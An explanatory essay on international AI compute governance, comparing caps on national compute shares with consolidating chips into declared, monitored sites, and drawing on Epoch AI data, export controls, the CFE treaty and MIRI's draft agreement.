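# Dispersal versus consolidation of AI compute under an international regime

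## Where AI compute is, and the two questions a siting rule answers

The most capable AI systems depend on very large numbers of specialised chips. In AI policy, "compute" refers to these chips and the work they can do. Governments could limit frontier AI (the most advanced systems of the day) by limiting compute. To do so, they would need a regime, meaning an agreement among states together with a body and procedures to carry it out. Any such regime has to decide where the chips may be located. Dispersal spreads compute among states so that none holds a dominant share. Consolidation gathers compute into fewer, declared and monitored sites, as in the draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. One rule can do both, because dispersal concerns how compute is divided among states and consolidation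 concerns the sites where it is kept.

### Chips, data centres and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. A data centre is a building that houses these chips, along with their power supply, cooling and network cables. A cluster is a group of thousands of chips connected by these cables so that they can work on a single task.

Companies use clusters to train AI models and to run them. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by passing huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and correcting its errors step by step. A frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer requests. Each answer takes little compute, but a popular service gives a great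 many of them. Much of the hardware can do either job, so counting chips is not enough to tell which one the owner is doing.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run's size is its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is the FLOP it performs per second. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so 100,000 of them perform roughly 10²⁰. At full speed, they would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a million seconds, or twelve days. Real runs reach only part of the rated speed, and at a third of it the same run takes about five weeks.

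Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, which express a chip's performance relative to one H100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, bases the conversion on each chip's highest rated speed on 8-bit numbers, which for the H100 is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 2025 Epoch listed plans for 550,000 newer Nvidia chips at Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee. Their combined rating was 2.8 × 10²¹ operations a second, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This rating leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data with their neighbours, both of which can affect how useful a chip is for a given workload. A treaty that set its limits in H100-equivalents would therefore count some chips as equal when they are not equally useful.

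### Counting chips

People can share an algorithm in a paper, a file or a conversation, and copying it is free and leaves the original in place. Chips are physical objects, nearly all designed by a handful of companies, and a large cluster of them needs a building, a grid connection and a cooling system. Epoch estimated the power demand of that phase of Colossus 2 at about 1,560 megawatts, which is more than a large nuclear reactor usually generates and hard to hide.

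Outsiders can therefore estimate the stock of AI chips without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes totals based on financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. Customs records provide more evidence, because a chip that crosses a border should appear as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its work on compute by country, describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

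That case also shows how inaccurate the count can be. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all Chinese compute. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Counting therefore works well for the large, commercial part of the stock but much less well for chips that somebody has a reason to conceal, which a regime would worry about most.

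Compute is also only one of the inputs that matter, though it is the one inspectors can see. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer FLOP to reach a given capability, so a fixed ceiling on chips permits more capable models each year, even if the chips are counted better.

### Who has the chips

The newest estimate of the distribution comes from Epoch's database of AI chip imports, launched in October 2026 and last updated on 12 November. It combines customs records with data on domestic production. By this measure, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is in other countries.

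An older Epoch AI estimate, still in circulation, put the United States at about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China at 15%, with Germany, Japan and France in marginal roles. The older and newer estimates measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that China's share fell by a third. The older figure came from a list of individual clusters that Epoch had identified, each with an owner, a location and a rating for how certain the entry was. The total therefore left out any cluster that nobody had reported. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the same data and cautioned that the Chinese numbers covered only verified systems and were lower bounds. The newer database is based on the flow of chips into each country, so it includes chips whether or not anyone has found the building they went to.

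The amount of AI compute has certainly grown since May 2025. Epoch estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that rate held over the eighteen months to November 2026, quarterly sales of compute quadrupled, and roughly three-quarters of all AI compute ever sold was sold after the May 2025 figure was taken. A regime that fixed national shares from a two-year-old survey would be basing them on chips that had since become a small part of the total.

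China's own production looks unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says the figure could be around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch ranks as the largest AI data centre in the world. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch also judged smuggling unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to make up the difference.

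A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a developer in a third. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That share is close to the 72% located in the United States, but the two do not cover all the same chips, because these companies run data centres in many countries. Use is harder to trace than location or ownership, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A regime could assign compute to states by location, ownership or use, and the results would differ. The comparison below uses location, the simplest of the three.

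### Two questions, four combinations

A siting rule has to answer two questions: how compute is split among states, and how many sites hold it. "Concentration" can mean either that one country has most of the chips or that the chips are in a few places. Compute can be concentrated or dispersed in each sense, which gives four combinations.

| | One state holds most compute | Several states hold comparable shares |
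|---|---|---|
| Few sites | Two campuses in the United States hold nearly all AI chips | Four equal campuses, one each in the United States, China, France and the United Arab Emirates |
| Many sites | Today's pattern: about 72% in the United States, across many data centres | Twenty states hold 5% each, every one of them in dozens of data centres |

Compute can be concentrated at a few sites and still be balanced among states. Suppose the parties adopt a share cap that limits each state to 30% of compute. The four equal campuses comply, because each host has 25%, and inspectors have four places to watch. Today's distribution fails the cap by a wide margin, even though the chips are spread across a great many buildings. Adding another hundred data centres in Texas and Virginia would scatter the chips further without improving the balance among states.

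They become incompatible only when there are very few sites. If no state may hold more than a fraction *c* of the total, at least 1/*c* states, rounded up, must host compute, and each needs at least one site. A 30% cap therefore requires at least four sites, a 20% cap five, and a 10% cap ten. Only a plan for fewer sites than the cap requires forces a choice between them. The extreme case is a single world facility, which puts 100% of the compute in one state.

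The balanced, few-site cell is somewhat plausible as engineering, because investors have planned gigawatt-scale sites outside the United States and China. Epoch's 2025 list of planned clusters included a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 was to build and to operate with US companies, a three-gigawatt campus in South Korea, and one-gigawatt projects in France and India. Some of these may never reach full size, and Epoch called several of its capacity figures very rough. The plans also do not show whether governments would accept equal sites.

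### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No treaty limits compute. The nearest thing to a negotiation is a set of talks between the United States and China, which began in September 2026 inside a round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence"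 is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

The expected agenda for the November US-China AI dialogue was modest. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天, listed a shared grading of AI risks, rules on what to report and how fast, and a wider framework for exchanges. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

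President Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official account, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global AI regulation the same day. A day later he told journalists that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Trump's two statements need not conflict, since rules between two countries are not global regulation. The only specific rule to emerge was that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved in the decision, as Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*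 (2026).

It is unclear whether officials also held the separate November round. The Chinese account of the summit does not mention it, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. None of these accounts mentions a limit on compute.

Compute did come up that week, as an object of rivalry. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and Chinese buyers had ordered few. For now, national export controls do more than any agreement to determine where AI chips go. These controls aim to preserve the US lead, which a share cap would reduce. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

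No regime is in operation yet, so the rival designs have no track record, and the case for each depends on how it would do on three tests. Verification cost is the money, inspectors and exposed secrets it takes for the parties to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Seizure risk is the danger that a host state, the state where a data centre is located, takes control of the compute there in breach of the agreement. Race risk is the danger that states rush AI development and neglect safety for fear of falling behind.

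## What a state's share is, and how a cap on it works

A state's compute share is its compute divided by the compute of all the states in the count. If state *i* has compute *Cᵢ* and all the states together have *C*, its share is

*sᵢ* = *Cᵢ* / *C*

A share cap sets a fraction *c* and requires *sᵢ* ≤ *c* for every state. Treaty negotiators would still have to settle which chips belong to state *i*, which states' chips count toward *C*, and whether *C* is the total that exists or the total the treaty allows.

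Because a state's own chips are part of *C*, it is easier to compare its holdings with those of all other states combined. If the others hold *R* in total, the cap allows state *i* at most *R* × *c*/(1 − *c*). A 50% cap lets a state hold as much as the rest combined, and a one-third cap lets it hold half as much. The limit changes with the others' total, so a state that buys nothing can exceed the cap if other states scrap old chips.

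### Territory, ownership and use

A regime could assign a chip to the state where it is located, the state where its owner is headquartered, or the state whose companies use it over the network. If Amazon owns a chip in Virginia and rents it to a Californian company, all three rules assign it to the United States, but they often give different results for chips in other countries.

Suppose a US cloud company owns a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi and rents all of it to a Japanese developer. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes US and Emirati plans for a centre of that size as part of a five-gigawatt cluster. At the power use Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2, one gigawatt would run about 900,000 H100-equivalents. If shares are measured by territory, this compute counts toward the share of the United Arab Emirates (UAE); if by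 ownership, that of the United States; and if by use, that of Japan.

The choice matters more as the campus grows. At five gigawatts, it would house about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If all other sites together had 20 million, 72% of them in the United States, the finished campus would lower the US share to 59% by territory. If US companies owned all the chips on the campus, it would raise the US share to 77% by ownership.

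Each count reflects a different kind of power. The UAE controls the land, the electricity supply and the police. The US government can order the owner to cut off a tenant. The Japanese developer gets the trained model and can move its weights to Japan. The counts also differ in how fast a state could change them. Moving racks of chips takes weeks or months and leaves customs records, a sale changes the owner in a day, and a new tenant can log in within minutes.

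US export rules already show how an ownership count could shift without any chip moving. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, let UAE government agencies and certain companies receive advanced chips there without a licence. The list in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) includes the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 and eight US companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the two Emirati companies must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define what becoming a US company means. If G42 did so by moving its headquarters to the United States, an ownership count would shift all of its chips from the UAE's share to the US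 share that day, while a territorial count would not change.

BIS also regulates how chips are used. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop customers from using remote access to get round the limits on shipping chips. If the tenant in Abu Dhabi were Chinese instead of Japanese, the owner's place on the approved list might not be enough, because it does not override restrictions on use.

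### How far legal reach extends beyond territory

Two principles of international law explain why several governments can claim authority over the same data centre. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle gives it jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often the two principles give jurisdiction to different states. The researchers identified 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, using news reports, government announcements and industry sources up to the third quarter of 2024, and recorded who operated each one. Few projects have published chip counts, so the researchers weighted the projects by investment.

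US companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the $360 billion invested. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share of investment was 56%. Projects operated by companies from the host country accounted for 11% of the total investment. A government that pays for data centres at home to escape foreign control may therefore still have a US company running them.

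Richardson and colleagues combined their 48% with an estimate that the United States has 54% of the world's large-scale data centre capacity. Adding the US-operated part of the remainder gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76% of world capacity within reach of US law. The 54% is for all large-scale data centres, and AI chips are more concentrated. Starting from Epoch AI's 72% for AI compute and applying the 56% operator share only to the 18% outside the United States and China instead gives about 82%.

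Both results are rough because the researchers found no operator for 36% of the investment, had little data on Chinese projects, and stopped collecting data before most of today's AI chips were sold. A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, since the company has to obey and the host government has to let it. Still, a territorial count would probably understate US influence by around ten percentage points.

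### The arithmetic of a cap

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, a round figure chosen for easy arithmetic. Under Epoch's shares from November 2026, the United States would have 14.4 million, China 2 million, and all other countries together 3.6 million. The United States would be the only state over a 50% or a one-third cap. The parties could bring its share under the cap by adding chips elsewhere, scrapping US chips, or shipping US chips abroad.

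| Cap on every state | Other states add chips | The United States scraps chips | The United States ships chips abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Others grow from 5.6 to 14.4 million; world total rises to 28.8 million | US compute falls to 5.6 million; world total falls to 11.2 million | 4.4 million move; world total stays at 20 million |
| One third | Others grow from 5.6 to 28.8 million; world total rises to 43.2 million | US compute falls to 2.8 million; world total falls to 8.4 million | 7.7 million move; world total stays at 20 million |

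Growth in other countries could bring the US share down to either cap within a year. If the world's stock of compute doubles every nine months, as Epoch estimates quarterly sales do, chipmakers would produce the 8.8 million H100-equivalents needed for the 50% cap in under five months, and the 23.2 million needed for the one-third cap in about ten. The United States could not install any of them during that time, and other countries would need roughly ten gigawatts of power for the 8.8 million alone. Governments that wanted to limit frontier AI would also have increased the world's compute by 44% to meet the 50% cap, or by 116% to meet the one-third cap.

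Scrapping chips limits AI development but requires a much larger sacrifice from one party, the United States, which would give up 61% of its compute under the 50% cap and 81% under the one-third cap. Shipping chips abroad doesn't change total compute, but the United States would be supplying its competitors with its own hardware, and no recipient could exceed the cap either. It is hard to imagine a US government accepting any of these options today.

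The answers also depend heavily on which survey the parties use. On Epoch's older shares, from May 2025, the United States would have 15 million of the same 20 million, China 3 million and everyone else 2 million. Meeting a 50% cap would then require either the other countries to triple their total, from 5 million to 15 million, or the United States to cut its own to 5 million.

The difference is largest for the one-third cap. If the other countries have only 2 million H100-equivalents, the United States and China could keep 2 million each, so China would lose a third of its compute. On the newer figures, China would lose nothing. Negotiators would therefore have good reason to dispute the inventory before discussing the percentage.

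### One third of Europe's tanks

Governments have written a share cap into a treaty before. In November 1990 the 22 members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) to limit major weapons between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains. Article VI aimed to leave no state with more than about a third of the weapons in that area (text printed by the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993). The treaty's ceilings covered five categories of weapons. The Soviet declarations come from a history of the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

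| | Permitted for all parties | Ceiling for one state | Ceiling as a share | Soviet Union declared, November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 40,000 | 13,300 | 33% | 20,694 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 60,000 | 20,000 | 33% | 29,348 |
| Artillery | 40,000 | 13,700 | 34% | 13,828 |
| Combat aircraft | 13,600 | 5,150 | 38% | 6,445 |
| Attack helicopters | 4,000 | 1,500 | 38% | 1,330 |

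The negotiators avoided the moving limit described earlier. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991) explained to the US Senate that they took a third of the *permitted* totals, not of the weapons that states actually had. Each ceiling was therefore a fixed number, and one state's cuts did not tighten another's limit. A compute regime could do the same by agreeing on a world total and giving every state a fixed ceiling, but it would need to revise the numbers far more often because compute, unlike tank fleets, doubles every nine months.

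The CFE negotiators mostly counted by ownership within a territory, so a US tank in West Germany used up part of the US allowance. For temporary reinforcements on Europe's northern and southern edges, they also counted by location. Each alliance could send up to 459 extra tanks to those regions, with no more than 153 going to any one country. A treaty can therefore combine the two counts, at least for objects that inspectors can see and that carry a national marking.

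The boundary caused the first crisis. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment out of the treaty area, mainly to places east of the Urals, according to FAS's *Reduction Years*. It declared about 71,600 pieces inside the area. Soviet diplomats said that 8,000 tanks had gone to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals. If those tanks had stayed, the Soviet Union would have been about 15,400 over its tank ceiling instead of 7,400. It also reassigned three army divisions to the navy and argued that the treaty did not cover them.

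The Soviet Union moved the equipment partly to avoid the treaty. Unilateral cuts and withdrawal agreements with Eastern European governments were also reasons, according to FAS's *The CFE Treaty*, a report to the US Congress. Ratification stalled until June 1991, when the Soviet Union promised to destroy at least 14,500 pieces, about a quarter of what it had moved. NATO inspectors had no right to visit the sites beyond the Urals and had to rely on satellites.

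This loophole would be worse for chips. A tank beyond the Urals has to travel back before it can threaten Berlin, but a chip in a country outside the regime can serve users inside it right away. Parties could ship chips to a non-member before the first inventory, keep using them remotely and still formally comply with a territorial cap. Closing the loophole would require either near-universal membership or counting the chips that parties use abroad.

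The reductions within the area were large. Russia's treaty weapons fell by 41% between July 1992 and November 1995, to 25,261 pieces, according to the FAS history. The one-third rule accounts for only part of the reductions. In a letter published with the White House text, the State Department had told the president that the rule would in practice affect only the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, much of the reduction came from separate ceilings for its successors. They divided the Soviet allowance among themselves in 1992, but the cuts they later declared fell 1,789 tanks short of the original obligation. Companies merge and move their headquarters far more often than states split, so a compute regime that counted by ownership would face a smaller version of this problem every year.

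In 1999 the treaty's parties negotiated a revision that set limits for individual countries instead of zones, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and withdrew on 7 November 2023, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). NATO members suspended their participation the same day. The US suspension took effect a month later, and Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, cited Russia's withdrawal and its invasion of Ukraine.

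The one-third ceiling probably didn't drive Russia out, since by 1995 Russia had less than half of what the five ceilings allowed in total. But Russia's exit is still a warning for a compute cap, which on current figures would also bind a single state, because the other parties would depend on that state's willingness to stay.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest thing to a share rule for AI chips was a unilateral US rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week in office, in January 2025. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) describes its three tiers. Eighteen close allies kept nearly unrestricted access to US chips, China and other adversaries remained blocked, and most of the world fell into a middle tier. A middle-tier country could import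 roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or double that if its government reached an agreement with Washington. Companies with special approval could exceed the national limit.

The share rules applied to companies with "universal" approval, which let a large cloud provider from the United States or a close ally build in most countries without a licence for each shipment. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy, set these limits on each company's total AI computing power:

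- A US company could place no more than 50% outside the United States.
- No company could place more than 25% outside the United States and the close allies.
- No company could place more than 7% in any single country outside that group.

BIS limited the fraction of a company's chips that could be in a given location. To calculate that fraction, the company had to count all the chips that it, its parent and its subsidiaries owned. Without permission, an approved company also could not train the most advanced closed models in a middle-tier country or rent out chips for such training to a company based there.

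These percentages did not directly cap any country's share of world compute, but they implied a limit. If the five US companies that owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 had all put the full 7% into the same middle-tier country, they would have placed about 5% of the world's compute there. The rule also forced some dispersal within the middle tier, because a company needed at least four countries to use its full 25%. But its overall purpose was the reverse of a share cap, since it required each US company to keep at least half of its compute in the United States, the same fraction that one proposal for an international AI project would place there.

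No company ever had to comply with these limits. The compliance date for most of the rule was 15 May 2025 (BIS, 2025). Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement. BIS has since formally repealed the rule, according to Gayed's investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

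Narrower controls have replaced it, and none of them fixes a country's or a company's share. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips even at their subsidiaries in other countries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The November rule on remote access also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted companies based in the United States. Under these rules, a US cloud provider may now put any fraction of its fleet in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence. Current policy therefore depends much more on who owns the chips than on how they are spread among countries.

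### Ratios between the United States and China

Some US proposals would fix the ratio of US to Chinese compute. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants officials to approve chip exports to China only while US data centres have at least ten times as much AI compute. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), a guest commentary, suggests a target of eight or nine to one, which would allow more sales. Fixed ratios between rival powers in arms control date back at least to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, but the US would set these ones alone.

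A looser ratio is already law. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, on condition that shipments of a product to China stay at or below 50% of its shipments to US customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies that limit to each product separately, so it doesn't control the overall balance of compute. AI Frontiers calculated that it could allow as many as 2 million sales. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent on Epoch's measure, so 2 million sales would double China's 2 million in the example and cut the US lead from about 7 to 1 to under 4 to 1. Chinese demand is unclear. AI Frontiers cited reports in April 2026 of orders for more than 2 million H200s, but reports from November gave much lower figures.

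A 50% cap treats all states alike and stops any of them from dominating, whereas a 10-to-1 ratio lets the United States grow without limit and restricts China to a tenth of the US total. The two rules could operate together, with 50% of compute in the United States, 5% in China and 45% elsewhere. The United States would then dominate its main rival but be balanced by the rest of the world combined, which is probably not what supporters of either rule have in mind.

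A ratio rule also makes policy depend on disputed measurements. AI Frontiers put the US advantage between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April 2026, while Epoch's November shares imply about 7 to 1. Moolenaar's rule would allow sales under most of the first range and stop them under the second figure, though the estimates may differ only because they measure different things. Estimates of Huawei's output also vary widely. The Trump administration thought the company could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000. A negotiated share cap would need the same estimates, but the parties could at least demand each other's records.

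### National totals and the largest cluster

One objection to capping national shares is that developers train a model on a single cluster, so a regime should limit the size of the largest cluster instead. Colossus 2, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, would fit inside the 2.8 million that the United States could keep after cutting down to a one-third share, so its owner could go on training exactly as before. Meanwhile, a country with 2 million H100-equivalents scattered across a hundred companies might have no cluster large enough for a frontier run.

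Defenders of national limits can answer that these limits also restrict cluster size, because nobody can assemble more chips than the country has, apart from those they rent abroad. Winter-Levy expected the Diffusion Rule's country limits to make it harder for companies to plan large clusters in middle-tier countries. A limit on cluster size alone would let a state build twenty clusters just below the threshold and connect them later, or order their owners to divide one training run among them.

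How well that answer holds depends on the size of the total. At a third of its rated speed, a stock of 50,000 H100s needs about ten weeks for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and almost two years for one of 10²⁷, so a national limit of that size restricts what a developer can attempt. But the 2.8 million H100-equivalents left to the United States after its cuts could finish the smaller run in about thirty hours if they worked together. If the parties met the cap by growth instead of cuts, the United States would keep all 14.4 million. A share cap can therefore leave several states with enough compute for a frontier run unless it is combined with a ceiling on the total or on single clusters.

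US officials have also considered basing rules on cluster size. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a proposal that would require light checks on shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and talks between governments for clusters of 200,000 or more under one operator in one country. Ten operators in the same country could each install 199,000 chips and stay out of the top tier. The country would then have almost 2 million chips, which only a limit on the national total would restrict.

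## What consolidation means, from declared sites to a single facility

Governments could consolidate the sites that house AI compute to varying degrees, whatever share of it each state holds. At the mild end, each state would declare its large data centres and let inspectors in. At the extreme, all states would send their frontier chips to a single campus.

### Four degrees of consolidation

| Degree | Who owns the chips | Who may use them |
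|---|---|---|
| Large sites, declared and monitored where they stand | Their present owners | The owners and their customers, for permitted work |
| Small clusters, moved into monitored sites | Their present owners, who no longer hold them | The owners, over the network |
| A few international sites | States, companies or an international body, with the body in control | States, through the body, up to a quota |
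| One facility | The international body | The body's own staff, with member states sharing the results |

Owners give up more at each step. A company loses some privacy when inspectors monitor its data centre. If it has to ship a small cluster elsewhere, it also loses physical possession of the chips. Its engineers may notice little difference, since most frontier developers already train on chips that other companies own. Once an international body controls the sites, governments as well as companies need its permission to compute. With a single facility, no state develops frontier AI on its own.

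States can declare sites and merge small clusters inside their own borders, so neither step changes the share of compute on any state's territory. International sites do change it, because every state that hosts none would have almost no compute on its territory.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for the two milder degrees of consolidation in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can do it safely. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²².

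Those limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Colossus 2, at half its rated speed, would perform 10²⁴ operations in about twelve minutes. Inspectors therefore need to know what a large data centre's chips are doing, not just that the data centre exists. Article V of the draft, "Chip Consolidation", puts the chips where inspectors can monitor their use.

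The article covers any cluster with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a task jointly. One rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips exceeds this threshold, as does every supercomputer. Because the definition includes memory, it covers some hardware that a count of H100-equivalents based only on speed would understate.

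Each state has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. In the same period, it gives the Coalition Technical Body, the regime's inspectorate, a register of every cluster's location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections. It then updates the register at least every 90 days. Other parties can send inspectors to watch the process, because neither the United States nor China would trust the other to report it accurately.

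Large data centres stay where they are and keep their private owners. Inspectors check that these centres do only non-AI work or permitted AI work, such as running old models. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is very onerous, because cloud customers already work this way. That is a fair answer for a start-up, but a hospital or defence laboratory may have bought its own chips to keep its data in the building, and it would lose more. The US government could force a move under its power to take private property for public purposes, but it would have to pay compensation.

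Inspectors must be able to reach the sites, for instance within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state keeps its chips in too many places to monitor, the Technical Body can order it to consolidate them at fewer sites. Article V gives no number for "too many", so states with 20 sites and 500 sites might both comply.

Further rules stop chips from going missing after the first inventory. Owners must give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Groups of chips below the threshold may stay anywhere, as long as nobody connects them into a larger cluster or moves them around to avoid monitoring.

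The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate large data centres within days or weeks, but say moving smaller clusters could take longer because receiving sites may need more capacity. A million H100-equivalents need about 1.1 gigawatts, and few operators have that much spare power.

The authors therefore describe a staged alternative in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. This order starts with the large sites, which inspectors can find much more easily, but it gives a cheating state more time to hide its small clusters. The authors compare the approach to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because other states had difficulty detecting them.

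Article V consolidates chips within each state and sets no share for any state. The United States would therefore keep its large lead over China, which has about a seventh of the chips. The next article presumes that chip sales between parties will be approved, so the shares could shift in either direction. But each country has a veto on the regime's Executive Council, and US and Chinese inspectors must both approve, in person and in writing, any training run above 10²² FLOP. China would thus have as much say as the United States over what American data centres train.

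### Why the line is at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips by working out how long a cluster of that size would need to reach the two training limits. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and the authors assume that training uses half of that speed:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

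10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.2 million seconds ≈ 2 years

The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so developers cannot gain by using the less precise format. The chips run at half the speed with 16-bit numbers, so both times double.

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could reach the monitored range in a week but would need two years to break the ban. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the threshold by accident. A lower threshold would catch more evaders, but inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

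The 16-chip line is weaker against further training of models that existed before the agreement. The draft bans more than 10²³ FLOP of such training, but 16 chips would reach that limit in 73 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the line may have to drop to 8 chips, which would stretch the time to about five months.

An evader could also split a run among many small clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, costing $50 million in chips at 2025 prices, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they cooperated without losing speed. In practice, slow links between the clusters would delay the exchange of data and slow the run considerably. The limit on memory is meant to make such splitting harder.

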